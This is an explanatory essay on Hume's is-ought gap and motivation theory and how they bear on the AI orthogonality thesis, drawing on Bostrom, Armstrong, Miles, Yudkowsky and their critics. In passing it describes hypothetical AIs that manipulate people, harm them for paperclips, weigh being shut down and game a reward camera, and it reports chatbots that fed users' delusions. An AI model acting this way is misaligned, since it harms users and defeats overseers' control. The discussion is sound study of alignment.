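# Hume's is-ought gap and the AI orthogonality thesis

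## What Hume argued and what the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how an agent's intelligence relates to what the agent wants. Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. If the thesis is true, an AI that became far more intelligent than people might come to want what is good, but its intelligence alone would not ensure this. Defenders often appeal to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone. These two doctrines are separate but easy to confuse.

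Many people expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. In two of them, people rated an AI comparable to current models, and some then read that a breakthrough had rapidly raised its intelligence. After reading this, they rated it as more moral, but also more dangerous. Across the nine studies, people inferred both moral competence and moral motivation from intelligence. The results are evidence about human intuitions and do not show what a very intelligent machine would want.

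### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal".

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves a final goal. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the example of money, which people want for what it buys. Saying that a machine "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses an informal test under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

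Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition leaves out whether the ends are worth having. His examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another that tries to maximise the number of paperclips.

The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. Bostrom allowed that a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex for them to handle and does not refer to their own intelligence.

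Worded this way, the thesis is an existence claim, that an agent with great intelligence and a given goal is possible. A claim about how likely someone is to build such an agent needs evidence about training methods and the people who use them. Similarly, a buyer who knows that a concrete hull can float still knows almost nothing about what the next boat on sale is made of. Bostrom noted in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. In LessWrong's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise words it as "there exists at least one possible agent such that", referring to the whole space of possible designs, and leaves open what any human researcher would want to build.

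The distinction between possibility and likelihood is easy to miss. Myers and Everett point out that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral alignment. They report that more capable deployed models do tend to match human moral intuitions better, which they credit largely to deliberate safety training. But in setting out the proponents' position, they add that knowing how intelligent an AI is should give "no diagnostic information" about its goals. That is a strong claim about likelihood, and it does not follow from the mere possibility of a highly intelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

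### Reason as the slave of the passions

Armstrong calls the thesis a narrower analogue of Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Hume's case for that view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) begins with motives and turns to morality later. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he attacked the old idea that reason and passion are in combat and that reason ought to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that "passion" here covers what people now call emotions, feelings and desires. "Reason" discovers truth and falsehood, either by comparing ideas, as in mathematics, or by working out from experience what causes what.

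Hume argued that neither demonstrative reasoning, such as arithmetic, nor causal reasoning supplies an impulse to act. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will settle a debt, but the arithmetic matters only because the merchant already has some purpose in paying. Similarly, someone who expects pleasure or pain from a thing feels drawn to it or averse, and then reasons about what would bring it about or prevent it. Hume accepted that when this reasoning changes, the action changes too, but he held that the impulse comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain and that reasoning only directs it. A person who cared about neither the cause nor the effect would not be moved to act by learning that one produces the other.

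Hume argued that because reason alone cannot produce an action, it cannot resist a desire alone either. Resisting a desire requires an opposing impulse, and anything that can supply one could also produce an action when no desire stood against it. This is the basis for his famous claim that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." On his view, when reason seems to overcome temptation, one passion is overcoming another. Some passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, can be so calm that people mistake them for reason.

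Hume's remaining argument is that reason cannot oppose a passion because a passion does not represent anything. A belief is true or false depending on whether it matches what it represents, and reason can oppose only what is false. For Hume, anger is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it cannot be true or false.

This looks like the weakest of the three arguments. Anger is normally anger at someone about something. Elijah Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, asks why a mental state could not both represent the world and guide action, as emotions seem to. He attributes Hume's confidence to a theory that mental contents are something like pictures. Millgram also thinks the opening argument begs the question by assuming that all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical. Someone who believes in practical reasoning, which ends in a new desire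 or intention, will count it as a third kind.

If passions cannot be false, some startling preferences are not irrational. Hume wrote that preferring "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Nor is it contrary to reason to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer a lesser good of one's own to a greater. Hume thought people could still rightly praise or blame an action, but that doing so did not mean reporting an error in reasoning.

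Hume allowed two loose senses in which a passion may be called unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, like fear of a burglar in an empty house, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then the fault lies in the judgment, and the passion gives way once the person sees the mistake. For example, someone who learns that a fruit tastes bad stops longing for it. Bostrom's sand-counting machine need not be unreasonable in either sense, because it can have true beliefs about Boracay and count efficiently.

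What philosophers now call the "Humean theory of motivation" says that belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), this remains the dominant view, though Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon are among those who reject it. Some opponents think a moral belief moves the believer directly, and others think it first produces a desire. This dispute is separate from the one over moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Michael Smith and Peter Railton, for instance, are realists who accept the Humean theory. A realist can still doubt that learning moral truths would be enough to move anyone.

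### From "is" to "ought"

The is-ought paragraph comes later in the *Treatise*, at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section on whether people use reason to tell good from evil. Hume remarked that writers on morality start with "is" and "is not" statements about God or human affairs, then move without comment to "ought" statements. He wrote that this "ought" expresses a new relation, and that it "seems altogether inconceivable" how anyone could deduce it from relations so different. Later philosophers named this the is-ought gap, or Hume's guillotine.

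Most twentieth-century readers took Hume to mean that, as a rule of logic, no conclusion about what ought to be follows validly from purely factual premises. For example, the fact that a drug will cure an infection does not by itself imply that the patient ought to take it. The argument also needs the premise that the patient ought to get well.

Charles Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, defends the rule that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is", but plays down its importance. He argues that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain substantive content that is missing from the premises. For example, no substantive conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention them, but nobody infers from this that hedgehogs stand apart from the rest of nature. The logician Arthur Prior had offered a counterexample to the rule: from the premise that tea-drinking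 is common in England, it follows that either this is so or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Pigden replies that the inference stays valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with any other phrase, such as "are hedgehogs". He therefore narrows the rule slightly to cover only conclusions in which the "ought" can't be replaced this way without affecting validity. Understood this way, the rule gives no reason to think that moral judgments aren't beliefs, or that moral facts can't be natural facts.

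In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Hsueh Qu reads Hume's is-ought paragraph as ruling out inductive as well as deductive inferences from "is" to "ought". In the eighteenth century, "deduction" could mean argument of any kind. Hume also concluded that reason does not perceive vice and virtue. That would not follow from a ban on strict logical proof alone, since Hume counted reasoning from experience as reason too. If Qu is right, Hume's ban also covers the sort of generalisation from examples that a learning system makes.

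Other readers doubt that Hume meant to ban the step from "is" to "ought". Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1959 that Hume takes this step himself. Qu illustrates this with Hume's verdict that the "monkish virtues", such as celibacy and fasting, are vices because they are harmful and disagreeable. Qu answers that Hume was relying on a moral premise, that harmful and disagreeable qualities are vices.

Some scholars instead read the paragraph as a point about how people first discover moral distinctions. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, nobody could arrive at the ideas of vice and virtue just by reasoning over neutral facts, because those ideas also require some feeling of approval or disapproval. People who already have the ideas may draw moral conclusions from facts about how character traits affect observers. The lines just before the paragraph favour this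 reading. Hume wrote that if you examine a wilful murder in every light, you will find motives, passions and thoughts but no vice, until you look inward and find your own disapproval. This reading seems to explain Hume's purpose at least as well as the logical one does. The logical rule, in Pigden's repaired form, does not depend on which reading of Hume is correct.

### How Hume joined the two doctrines

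The Humean theory of motivation is about what motivates an agent to act, while the is-ought gap is about which conclusions follow from which premises. Suppose a woman accepts that everyone ought to help the injured, sees that her neighbour is injured, and concludes that she ought to help. Her inference respects the is-ought gap because one of its premises already contains an "ought", but she may still feel no inclination to help. Even if the Humean theory is wrong and a belief alone can motivate someone to act, this doesn't show that an "ought" follows from an "is", because motivating an action is different from logically supporting a conclusion.

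Hume wrote that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He was arguing against philosophers who held that the same eternal measures of right and wrong bind every rational mind. He argued that they would have to show a necessary connection between moral truths and the will, one that held in every well-disposed mind, however much such minds differed in other respects. Hume thought nobody could prove this in advance, because we learn what causes what only from experience.

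That passage is closer to Bostrom's thesis than the more famous is-ought paragraph is. It lends the existence claim some support, because Hume also held, in a line Qu quotes from elsewhere in the *Treatise*, that whatever one can clearly conceive is possible. An intelligent mind that knows what is right and does not care seems easy enough to conceive. The passage doesn't help with the likelihood claim, because on Hume's own principles we learn how minds of a given kind actually behave by observing them.

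Hume nonetheless used his doctrine about motives to support his doctrine about morals. He wrote that "morals excite passions, and produce or prevent actions," since people do things because they think them obligatory and hold back from what they think unjust. He held that reason alone does neither, and concluded that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. The argument works only if moral opinions move people without the help of some further desire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume gives no support for this. The premise comes close to what philosophers now call motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings at least some motivation to do it. The argument also needs the doubtful causal principle that if reason alone cannot produce an action, and a moral judgment can, then reason alone cannot produce the moral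 judgment.

This argument slightly complicates the use of Hume to support the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom reports him as holding that beliefs alone, including beliefs about what it would be good to do, cannot motivate, but here Hume holds that opinions about duty do move people. His argument still supports Bostrom's side because he thinks a mind that only reasoned would never form those opinions, and so would never be moved by them.

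Hume granted in *Of the influence of belief* that believing in a coming pleasure or pain affects the passions much as feeling it would, only less strongly. Believing that the house is burning, for example, alarms a person in a way that an idle thought of fire does not. Such a belief seems to create a desire without any earlier desire, which the modern Humean theory does not allow. One reply, which Qu takes from the Hume scholar Rachel Cohon, is that these beliefs only produce passions, and the passions motivate action. Hume was also describing people, and he called the perception of pleasure and pain implanted in the human mind, which leaves room for minds that lack it.

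Scholars also disagree about whether Hume thought reason requires people to take the means to their ends. On the common reading, it does, and it requires nothing else in practical matters. Millgram argues that Hume's arguments, if valid, show that there is no practical reasoning of any kind. On this reading, someone who wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator and feels no desire to fetch it has made no mistake. *Humean Rationality* (2025) argues instead that Hume's theory contains normative elements that go beyond the purely instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Hume never states whether failing to take the known means to an end is contrary to reason.

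The orthogonality thesis is compatible with any of these answers, because Bostrom's "intelligence" is a set of skills, and an agent may have and use those skills whether or not reason demands it. But the answers affect how closely Bostrom's vocabulary matches Hume's. On Millgram's reading of Hume, a machine that wanted paperclips and knew exactly how to make them, but did nothing, would be no less rational than one that made them.

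## The case that the is-ought gap separates intelligence from goals: Miles and Yudkowsky

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, both apply the is-ought gap to machines. Miles argues that the gap separates intelligence from goals. Yudkowsky says the orthogonality thesis needs only a weaker claim than Hume's, and his version of the argument holds up better.

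### Miles and the stamp collector

Miles made his 2018 video to respond to viewers of his earlier description of a very powerful AI whose only final goal is to collect stamps, and which ends up turning the world into stamps. Some viewers objected that such a single-minded machine would be stupid. Others said that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at moral reasoning, so if it decided to kill everyone, that must be the right thing to do. The participants studied by Myers and Everett made a similar inference from intelligence to morality. Miles thinks both groups of viewers made the same mistake.

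1. Every statement is either an is-statement or an ought-statement, and ought-statements include those about goals and values.
2. No ought-statement follows from is-statements alone. "It's snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" sounds complete. But snow means cold, and cold may mean freezing to death, and still nothing follows about the coat until someone adds a premise such as "you ought to stay alive".
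3. An agent's intelligence is its effectiveness at pursuing its goals. This depends on answering is-questions well, such as what the world is like and what would happen if the agent did one thing or another.
4. One can think of an agent's goals as ought-statements.
5. A belief can be stupid given the evidence. An action or an instrumental goal can be stupid only relative to some further goal. A final goal serves no further goal, so there is nothing to judge it against.
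6. Intelligence therefore lies on one side of the is-ought gap and goals lie on the other, so the orthogonality thesis is true.

Someone who sees a snowman through the window, concludes that the day is warm and goes out without a coat is being stupid. Going out without a coat may be sensible for someone who has just left a sauna. Looking for a pogo stick is a stupid way to reach a distant town, but perhaps a good way to have fun. Collecting stamps seems stupid because it does little to get people what they want, but the stamp collector doesn't want those things.

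Some viewers would not call such a machine intelligent. Miles replies that they can use the word however they like, but a machine that always outmanoeuvres them will still kill them. He also answers those who trust in moral reasoning, saying that the stamp collector could understand human ethics perfectly and use that understanding only to manipulate people.

The claim that there is nothing to judge a final goal against could mean that a final goal can't be a failure of intelligence, which follows from how Miles defines intelligence. It could also mean that no final goal can be mistaken in any way, which moral realists will dispute. Miles doesn't need this stronger claim, because the stamp collector might be wrong to want stamps and still be very good at getting them.

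### Two plans and one set of forecasts

Suppose several machines must each choose between two plans. Plan A has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 paperclips, and plan B has a 50% chance of producing 3,000. A plan that fails produces none. Plan B also harms people. The machines agree on all of this but rank the plans differently.

| What the machine compares | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
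| Expected number of paperclips | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,500 | B |
| Harm to people first, then paperclips | No harm | Harm | A |
| Chance of at least 1,000 paperclips | 90% | 50% | A |

Better forecasts would not resolve these machines' disagreement, because their forecasts are already the same. Even if we know that a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, we can't tell which plan it will choose. It might choose the plan that makes more paperclips on average or the one with less risk.

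Facts still affect what each machine does. If the machine that puts harm first had wrongly forecast that B was harmless, it would have chosen B. Correcting the forecast would have switched its choice to A without changing its ranking.

### A gap in inference is not a gap in causation

The example shows that a ranking doesn't follow logically from forecasts, but not that a machine's ranking will stay the same as its forecasts improve. The is-ought gap is a claim about valid arguments, and people's goals change for many other reasons. Someone might visit a slaughterhouse and lose all desire for meat, and a brain injury can change what a person wants without any reasoning.

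If a law of psychology made any mind that understood suffering well enough start wanting to prevent it, Hume's is-ought gap would still hold, because nobody would have deduced an "ought" from an "is". But if high intelligence also always brought that understanding, a highly intelligent agent that cared only about stamps would be impossible.

Science has a similar gap. Scientists can't validly deduce what they haven't observed from what they have, but they make predictions anyway. In *What kind of is-ought gap...?*, Magnus and Mandle explain that scientists can be described either as adding premises that connect the two or as following rules of inference that allow the step without further premises. A mind could likewise have a rule that takes it from facts to preferences. In draft material for his LessWrong page on the orthogonality thesis, Yudkowsky gives the example of a rule that ranks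 an action that would destroy the world below one that would not. Such a rule seems to be an "ought" in disguise, but we can't determine by logic alone which minds have rules like this.

Miles also treats goals as ought-statements, but a goal need not be a statement. The stamp collector can have the goal of collecting stamps without believing that it ought to.

His argument therefore needs another premise, such as a version of the Humean theory of motivation strong enough to imply that beliefs cannot create new final goals. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws on this part of Hume instead of the is-ought gap. It cites his view that reason is the slave of passion and that nobody can rationally derive a passion, and infers that an artificial general intelligence would use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless". This comes closer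 to supporting the thesis, but philosophers dispute the Humean theory, and a belief might still cause a passion that nobody can rationally derive.

The other candidate is a premise about the agent's design, and Miles comes close to stating one near the end of the video. The stamp collector is intelligent because it can work out how many stamps would result from sending different data over the internet. Miles asks how good it would have to be at this before it stopped caring about stamps and started caring about feeding the hungry. If the machine only makes this calculation and acts on the result, it seems that no level of skill would change its goal. This argument depends on how the machine works and makes little use of is-ought reasoning.

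### Minds as physical systems

Yudkowsky had made an argument about causes ten years earlier, in the 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He argued that an AI is its code, with no core of reasonableness beneath it that a good enough argument would always reach. If one physical system responds to an argument by agreeing, it should be possible to build another that responds differently. He imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. In a near-copy, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

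Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. A claim about every mind that a trillion bits or fewer could specify has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. A commenter on the LessWrong page compares this to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. The comparison is fair, because a huge number of candidates makes an exception plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

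The argument from physical causes also applies beyond morality. The essay describes someone who draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel and puts the chance of red on the next draw at 5/7. Another mind could start from different assumptions, follow the same laws of probability, and arrive at 2/7. Both minds are possible, but if most of the balls are red, the second will predict badly. Someone could also build a mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, but it would probably be bad at many things. So the essay gives good reason to think that, for any moral argument, some possible mind would reject it, but it doesn't show that a highly intelligent mind would. The same reasoning implies that some possible minds would adopt a new final goal on learning that it was snowing, which counts against any suggestion that facts never change goals.

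In his later draft, Yudkowsky replies to the comparison with 2 + 2 = 5 that a ranking of actions is not a direct property of the material world. A designer can therefore change how an agent ranks actions without changing how it predicts the behaviour of quarks, whereas changing its arithmetic would damage its predictions. He uses Hume to explain why rankings can change independently of predictions.

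### Yudkowsky's two pictures

Yudkowsky wrote his LessWrong page on the thesis for Arbital, an earlier website. He describes ought-statements as those that rely on an ordering of actions or outcomes from worse to better. "It's better to go outside than stay inside" uses that ordering, while "it's sunny outside" doesn't. He leaves open what the ordering is, and whether Hume was right that nobody can derive it from facts. The thesis requires only that people can settle questions of simple fact by looking at the world and reasoning from other simple facts, without using the ordering. You can find out whether it's sunny without knowing whether going out is better, even though you may need to know whether it's sunny to decide if going out is better.

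Yudkowsky calls this a much weaker version of Hume's thesis, though strictly it is a claim about the opposite direction. Hume doubted that anyone could get from "is" to "ought", whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires that one can reach an "is" without going through an "ought". Yudkowsky's claim could be true even if Hume was wrong. If facts about suffering did imply moral duties, a machine could still predict the weather or the output of a paperclip factory without thinking about duties.

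To find things out, an agent has to decide which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing time on, and these decisions seem to need some ranking. Yudkowsky raises this complication in the draft and answers that an agent can rank experiments by how much they would help it make paperclips. A machine that only wanted paperclips would still have a reason to study electromagnetism if that would eventually lead to more of them.

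He then offers two ways to picture a paperclip maximiser. In the simpler one, which we can call the rival-ranking picture, "leads to more paperclips" has the role in the machine's reasoning that "better" has in ours. The machine can predict what each plan would do as well as we can, and then choose by its own ranking. In the example above, it ranks B above A because 1,500 is more than 900. This ranking involves no judgement about whether the people B harms are worth less than paperclips.

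If our ranking is better justified, why wouldn't such an intelligent machine notice? One could answer that "better justified" belongs to another ranking, which the machine doesn't use either, but this makes it sound as though the machine has its own standard of justification and disagrees with us about whose is correct.

Yudkowsky prefers a facts-only picture, in which the machine considers only is-questions and never judges what it ought to do. It predicts how many paperclips each action would produce, then takes one that would produce a lot of them. If it rewrites its own code, it chooses the new code the same way, by predicting how many paperclips would result from running it.

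This is why the thesis doesn't imply moral relativism, in the sense that all moral standards are equally justified. The machine's choice of B is evidence that B is likely to produce more paperclips, but it isn't evidence about whether B is right, because the machine never calculated that. A chess program doesn't calculate whether its opponent is enjoying the game, and nobody concludes from this that enjoyment doesn't matter. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can accept that the paperclip maximiser is possible and still say that its actions are objectively terrible.

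The facts-only picture also gives the best reply to the objection that facts might cause a mind to change its goals, because it describes a machine whose moral knowledge cannot change its goal. The machine may know that B harms people, that nearly everyone would condemn it and, if there are moral truths, that it is wrong. These facts affect the machine's choice only if they affect the number of paperclips, for example because angry people might shut the factory down.

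### Could such a machine be highly intelligent?

A critic could accept that a simple machine like this is possible but deny that it could ever become very intelligent. Yudkowsky agrees that his stronger form of the thesis would be false if a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only because some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. He asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and they wouldn't forget to eat while doing it. So an intelligent mind can do this reasoning, and he sees no reason why another mind couldn't do it without being paid.

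Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument, without mentioning Hume, in *Orthogonality*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example uses tiny titanium cubes instead of paperclips. A person who had to sell cubes to feed their family wouldn't stop making them on realising that cubes are boring. For every mind that could work out how to make cubes for pay, they write, there is another that "just has those calculations hooked right into the action system". Such an AI could pass a written exam on ethics and still choose whichever action makes the most cubes.

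The book also tells a story about birdlike aliens who evolved to care about having a "correct" number of stones in their nests, meaning a prime number. In the supplement, one of them says that thirteen really is correct and nine really isn't, but that aliens who don't care about this are not disagreeing with her. They are like aliens without a sense of humour, whose existence wouldn't prove that no jokes are funny. The humourless aliens could learn to predict which jokes people laugh at without finding any funny.

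This makes the facts-only picture easy to understand, but it adds a claim. The bird says there is no cosmic measuring stick for humour and that the standard is "in us". Many moral realists would deny that morality is like this, but they can still accept the point about the cube-making machine, which doesn't depend on where moral standards come from.

The argument about pay is persuasive, but it assumes that the calculations would work equally well outside the paid worker's mind. The worker's curiosity, habits and other human motives may also help with the thinking. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a related doubt in comments on Yudkowsky's page. He suggested that a system's general-purpose behaviour might have to reflect its goals to some extent, so that complex goals would be at least slightly harder to pursue. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high,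 but he was willing to call it at least "very likely" that an agent with a given goal could be half as efficient as any other. His doubts are not reassuring, since he thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be the goal that didn't work.

Yudkowsky also points to mathematical designs for agents that pursue whatever goal one specifies. These designs show that an agent with unlimited resources could have a strange goal, but they need enormous computing power. He reports that as of early 2017, the most recent designs for agents that reason about their own future versions needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially. Someone who thinks that every efficient AI would be kind has to explain why engineers could find shortcuts for protecting life but none for making paperclips, which is a good challenge to that view but doesn't disprove it.

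### From possible machines to trained ones

If this argument works, it establishes the existence claim, but it doesn't show that trained AI systems are built like the machine in the facts-only picture. Yudkowsky notes in his draft that some agents' apparent goals might shift as their intelligence increases. He and Soares say in the supplement that the thesis doesn't imply anything about how easy it is to create an AI with a particular goal, and that any given training method will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

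Miles goes further at the end of his video, saying that knowing an agent's level of intelligence tells you nothing about its goals. This is a claim about likelihood, and neither Hume's guillotine nor the stamp collector supports it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then relying on the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation.

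Yudkowsky has also sometimes treated different claims as equivalent. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a summary in which Yudkowsky equates the thesis with several statements, including that intelligence can serve any compact goal, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and assumed that the other statements meant roughly the same thing. But they have different meanings, since the first is about which machines are possible and the last is about what it takes to make a moral judgment.

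*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reasonable point about animals, and it gives a reason to doubt that the separation is absolute in every system that learns, though it doesn't show that the machine in the facts-only picture is impossible.

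Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence about trained systems in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page of the supplement from August 2025. It describes chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, telling them they were brilliant or had a special mission. The same chatbots could explain why nobody should treat a vulnerable person this way. In one case, a man escaped a delusion partly by consulting a second chatbot, which quickly recognised that the first one's claims were baseless. When journalists tested the second chatbot in a similar conversation, it encouraged the delusion too.

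Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the chatbots knew better and didn't care. The cases show that a trained system can describe good behaviour and then fail to behave that way. But the second chatbot judged well when it read the conversation fresh, so a long conversation may have impaired its judgment about what was happening. That would be a failure to apply what it knew, which is different from having a goal that moral knowledge can't change.

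## The case that the thesis does not need Hume: Bostrom and Armstrong

Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong argues from the is-ought gap. Bostrom uses Hume's theory of motivation to answer one objection, and then explains how the thesis could be true without it. Armstrong mentions Hume only as an analogy and argues from the ways someone could build an intelligent machine.

### The objection that Hume answers

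The philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, sets out the objection in steps. More intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones. Accurate moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them and rule out some goals. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals. A superintelligent paperclip maker, for example, would work out that it is wrong to demolish a hospital for its steel, and would stop wanting to.

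If beliefs never motivate without a separate desire, the argument fails, because the machine could know that the demolition was wrong and still have no motive to refrain. Bostrom says that the thesis can "draw support" from Hume in this way but does not presuppose the Humean theory, and he offers three alternatives. These matter a good deal because, as Danaher notes, Bostrom gives no formal argument for the thesis and mostly defends it against objections.

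### Three ways to do without Hume

Bostrom's simplest alternative is that a machine might have a desire strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs give it. This is compatible with motivational internalism, which requires only that moral beliefs motivate to some degree. Danaher replied that moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, probably do so very strongly, since believing that something is wrong gives you a decisive reason not to do it. But people often do things they believe are wrong, so a critic would have to explain why highly intelligent agents never would.

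Admittedly, if moral beliefs motivated the machine even slightly, it would not care only about paperclips. It would choose the less harmful of two plans that made equally many paperclips, but it would still demolish the hospital whenever that made more.

Bostrom also suggests that a machine could become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Danaher at first found this puzzling, because being good at finding means to ends seems to include forming accurate beliefs about the world. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, Danaher (2014) later called the suggestion a harder claim to defeat and compared it with Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution selects for survival and need not produce minds that form true beliefs. But Bostrom's suggestion doesn't require the machine to believe anything false. The machine could know a great deal about steel, shipping and what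 people tend to condemn, yet have no view about what is wrong.

The remaining possibility is a machine so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, so the objection about motivating beliefs would not apply to it. In 2012 Bostrom added that this possibility would support the orthogonality thesis if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. Danaher rightly objected that this condition merely restates the thesis. The fact that a machine avoids the objection about motivating beliefs gives no reason to think it could have any goal.

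### Is this distance from Hume real?

Danaher wrote that Bostrom "wisely avoids" relying on the Humean theory, which may be false. A LessWrong commenter who accepts the theory thought this was too fine a distinction to matter. The commenter argued that motivations are strong or weak only relative to one another, so a machine with an overriding desire is just one whose beliefs motivate it weakly, and Hume was close enough to right. The commenter also argued that if a machine can plan well without acquiring any motivating beliefs, the thoughts it uses for prediction are separate from those that motivate it, which is roughly what the Humean theory says.

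The resemblance is real, but the Humean theory is about every agent, while the existence claim requires only one highly intelligent agent for each goal. If moral beliefs moved every human being without the help of a desire, the Humean theory would be false, but it could still be possible to build a machine whose beliefs don't change its final goal, or don't change it enough to matter. Bostrom therefore needs something like Hume's separation to hold only in some possible minds, which need not include ours.

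Bostrom kept the wording of the thesis almost unchanged in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, but moved Hume from the main text to an endnote. He wrote that the thesis only superficially resembles older philosophical positions and is narrower than they are. He also deleted the sentence that Danaher had criticised for restating the thesis, without replacing it with another argument.

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that Bostrom also stopped calling the constraints on the thesis "weak". It argues that these constraints defeat the thesis, because vast numbers of goals are too complex for a given mind or would undermine themselves. This is a fair criticism of the claim that literally any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, but it gives no reason to expect a highly intelligent machine to be kind.

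### Intelligence and rationality

Bostrom words the thesis in terms of intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" to cover what an agent wants as well as how it pursues it. He takes an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), about a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. Offered a choice on Sunday between agony on Tuesday and a mild headache on Wednesday, he picks the agony. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

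Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if any fully rational agent would understand objective moral facts and act on them, a machine could lack whatever further faculty this takes and still plan very well. Bostrom wants to know what a powerful system would do, and its planning ability matters for that whether or not it counts as fully rational.

Danaher called this "a dubious definitional game". He suspected that anyone really good at planning couldn't stay indifferent to their future Tuesdays. On Tuesday the man will try to escape the agony he chose on Sunday, but a good planner could foresee this and make sure he couldn't back out. Skill at planning makes the preference easier to act on, and it isn't clear why it would make the preference disappear. Danaher admitted he had no idea whether a superintelligent agent could have this preference, and thought nobody would know until someone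 built one.

### Machines that could exist in theory

Armstrong replaces Hume's "reason" and "morality" with "intelligence" and "final goals", which carry fewer assumptions about what an agent ought to want. He sets aside the debate over moral realism because experiments cannot currently settle it, but he thinks the question of what motives people could program into a machine is mainly empirical. He notes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to hold back because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. His restricted thesis excludes only odd goals, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

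Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. In a draft on LessWrong, he wrote that AIXI works for any utility function, meaning any way of scoring outcomes by how much the agent wants them. This made the thesis seem "trivially true" for theoretical agents. A commenter replied that AIXI can only maximise a reward that arrives through its senses. It considers every computable world that might be producing its sensory data, and these worlds have no common vocabulary in which a programmer could define a paperclip.

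Armstrong thanked the commenter and changed the argument. In the published version, he pairs any measurable goal with a reward signal, which AIXI then maximises, and says in a footnote that he is ignoring the difficulties of measuring a goal. Those difficulties matter because, if a camera counts paperclips and AIXI gets a reward for each one, AIXI might do best by putting a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera. So the example shows that the same intelligence can serve any reward signal, but not quite that it can serve any goal. Armstrong also added an imagined supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. That agent could pursue real paperclips if it could recognise them in the predictions, but nobody could build the supercomputer.

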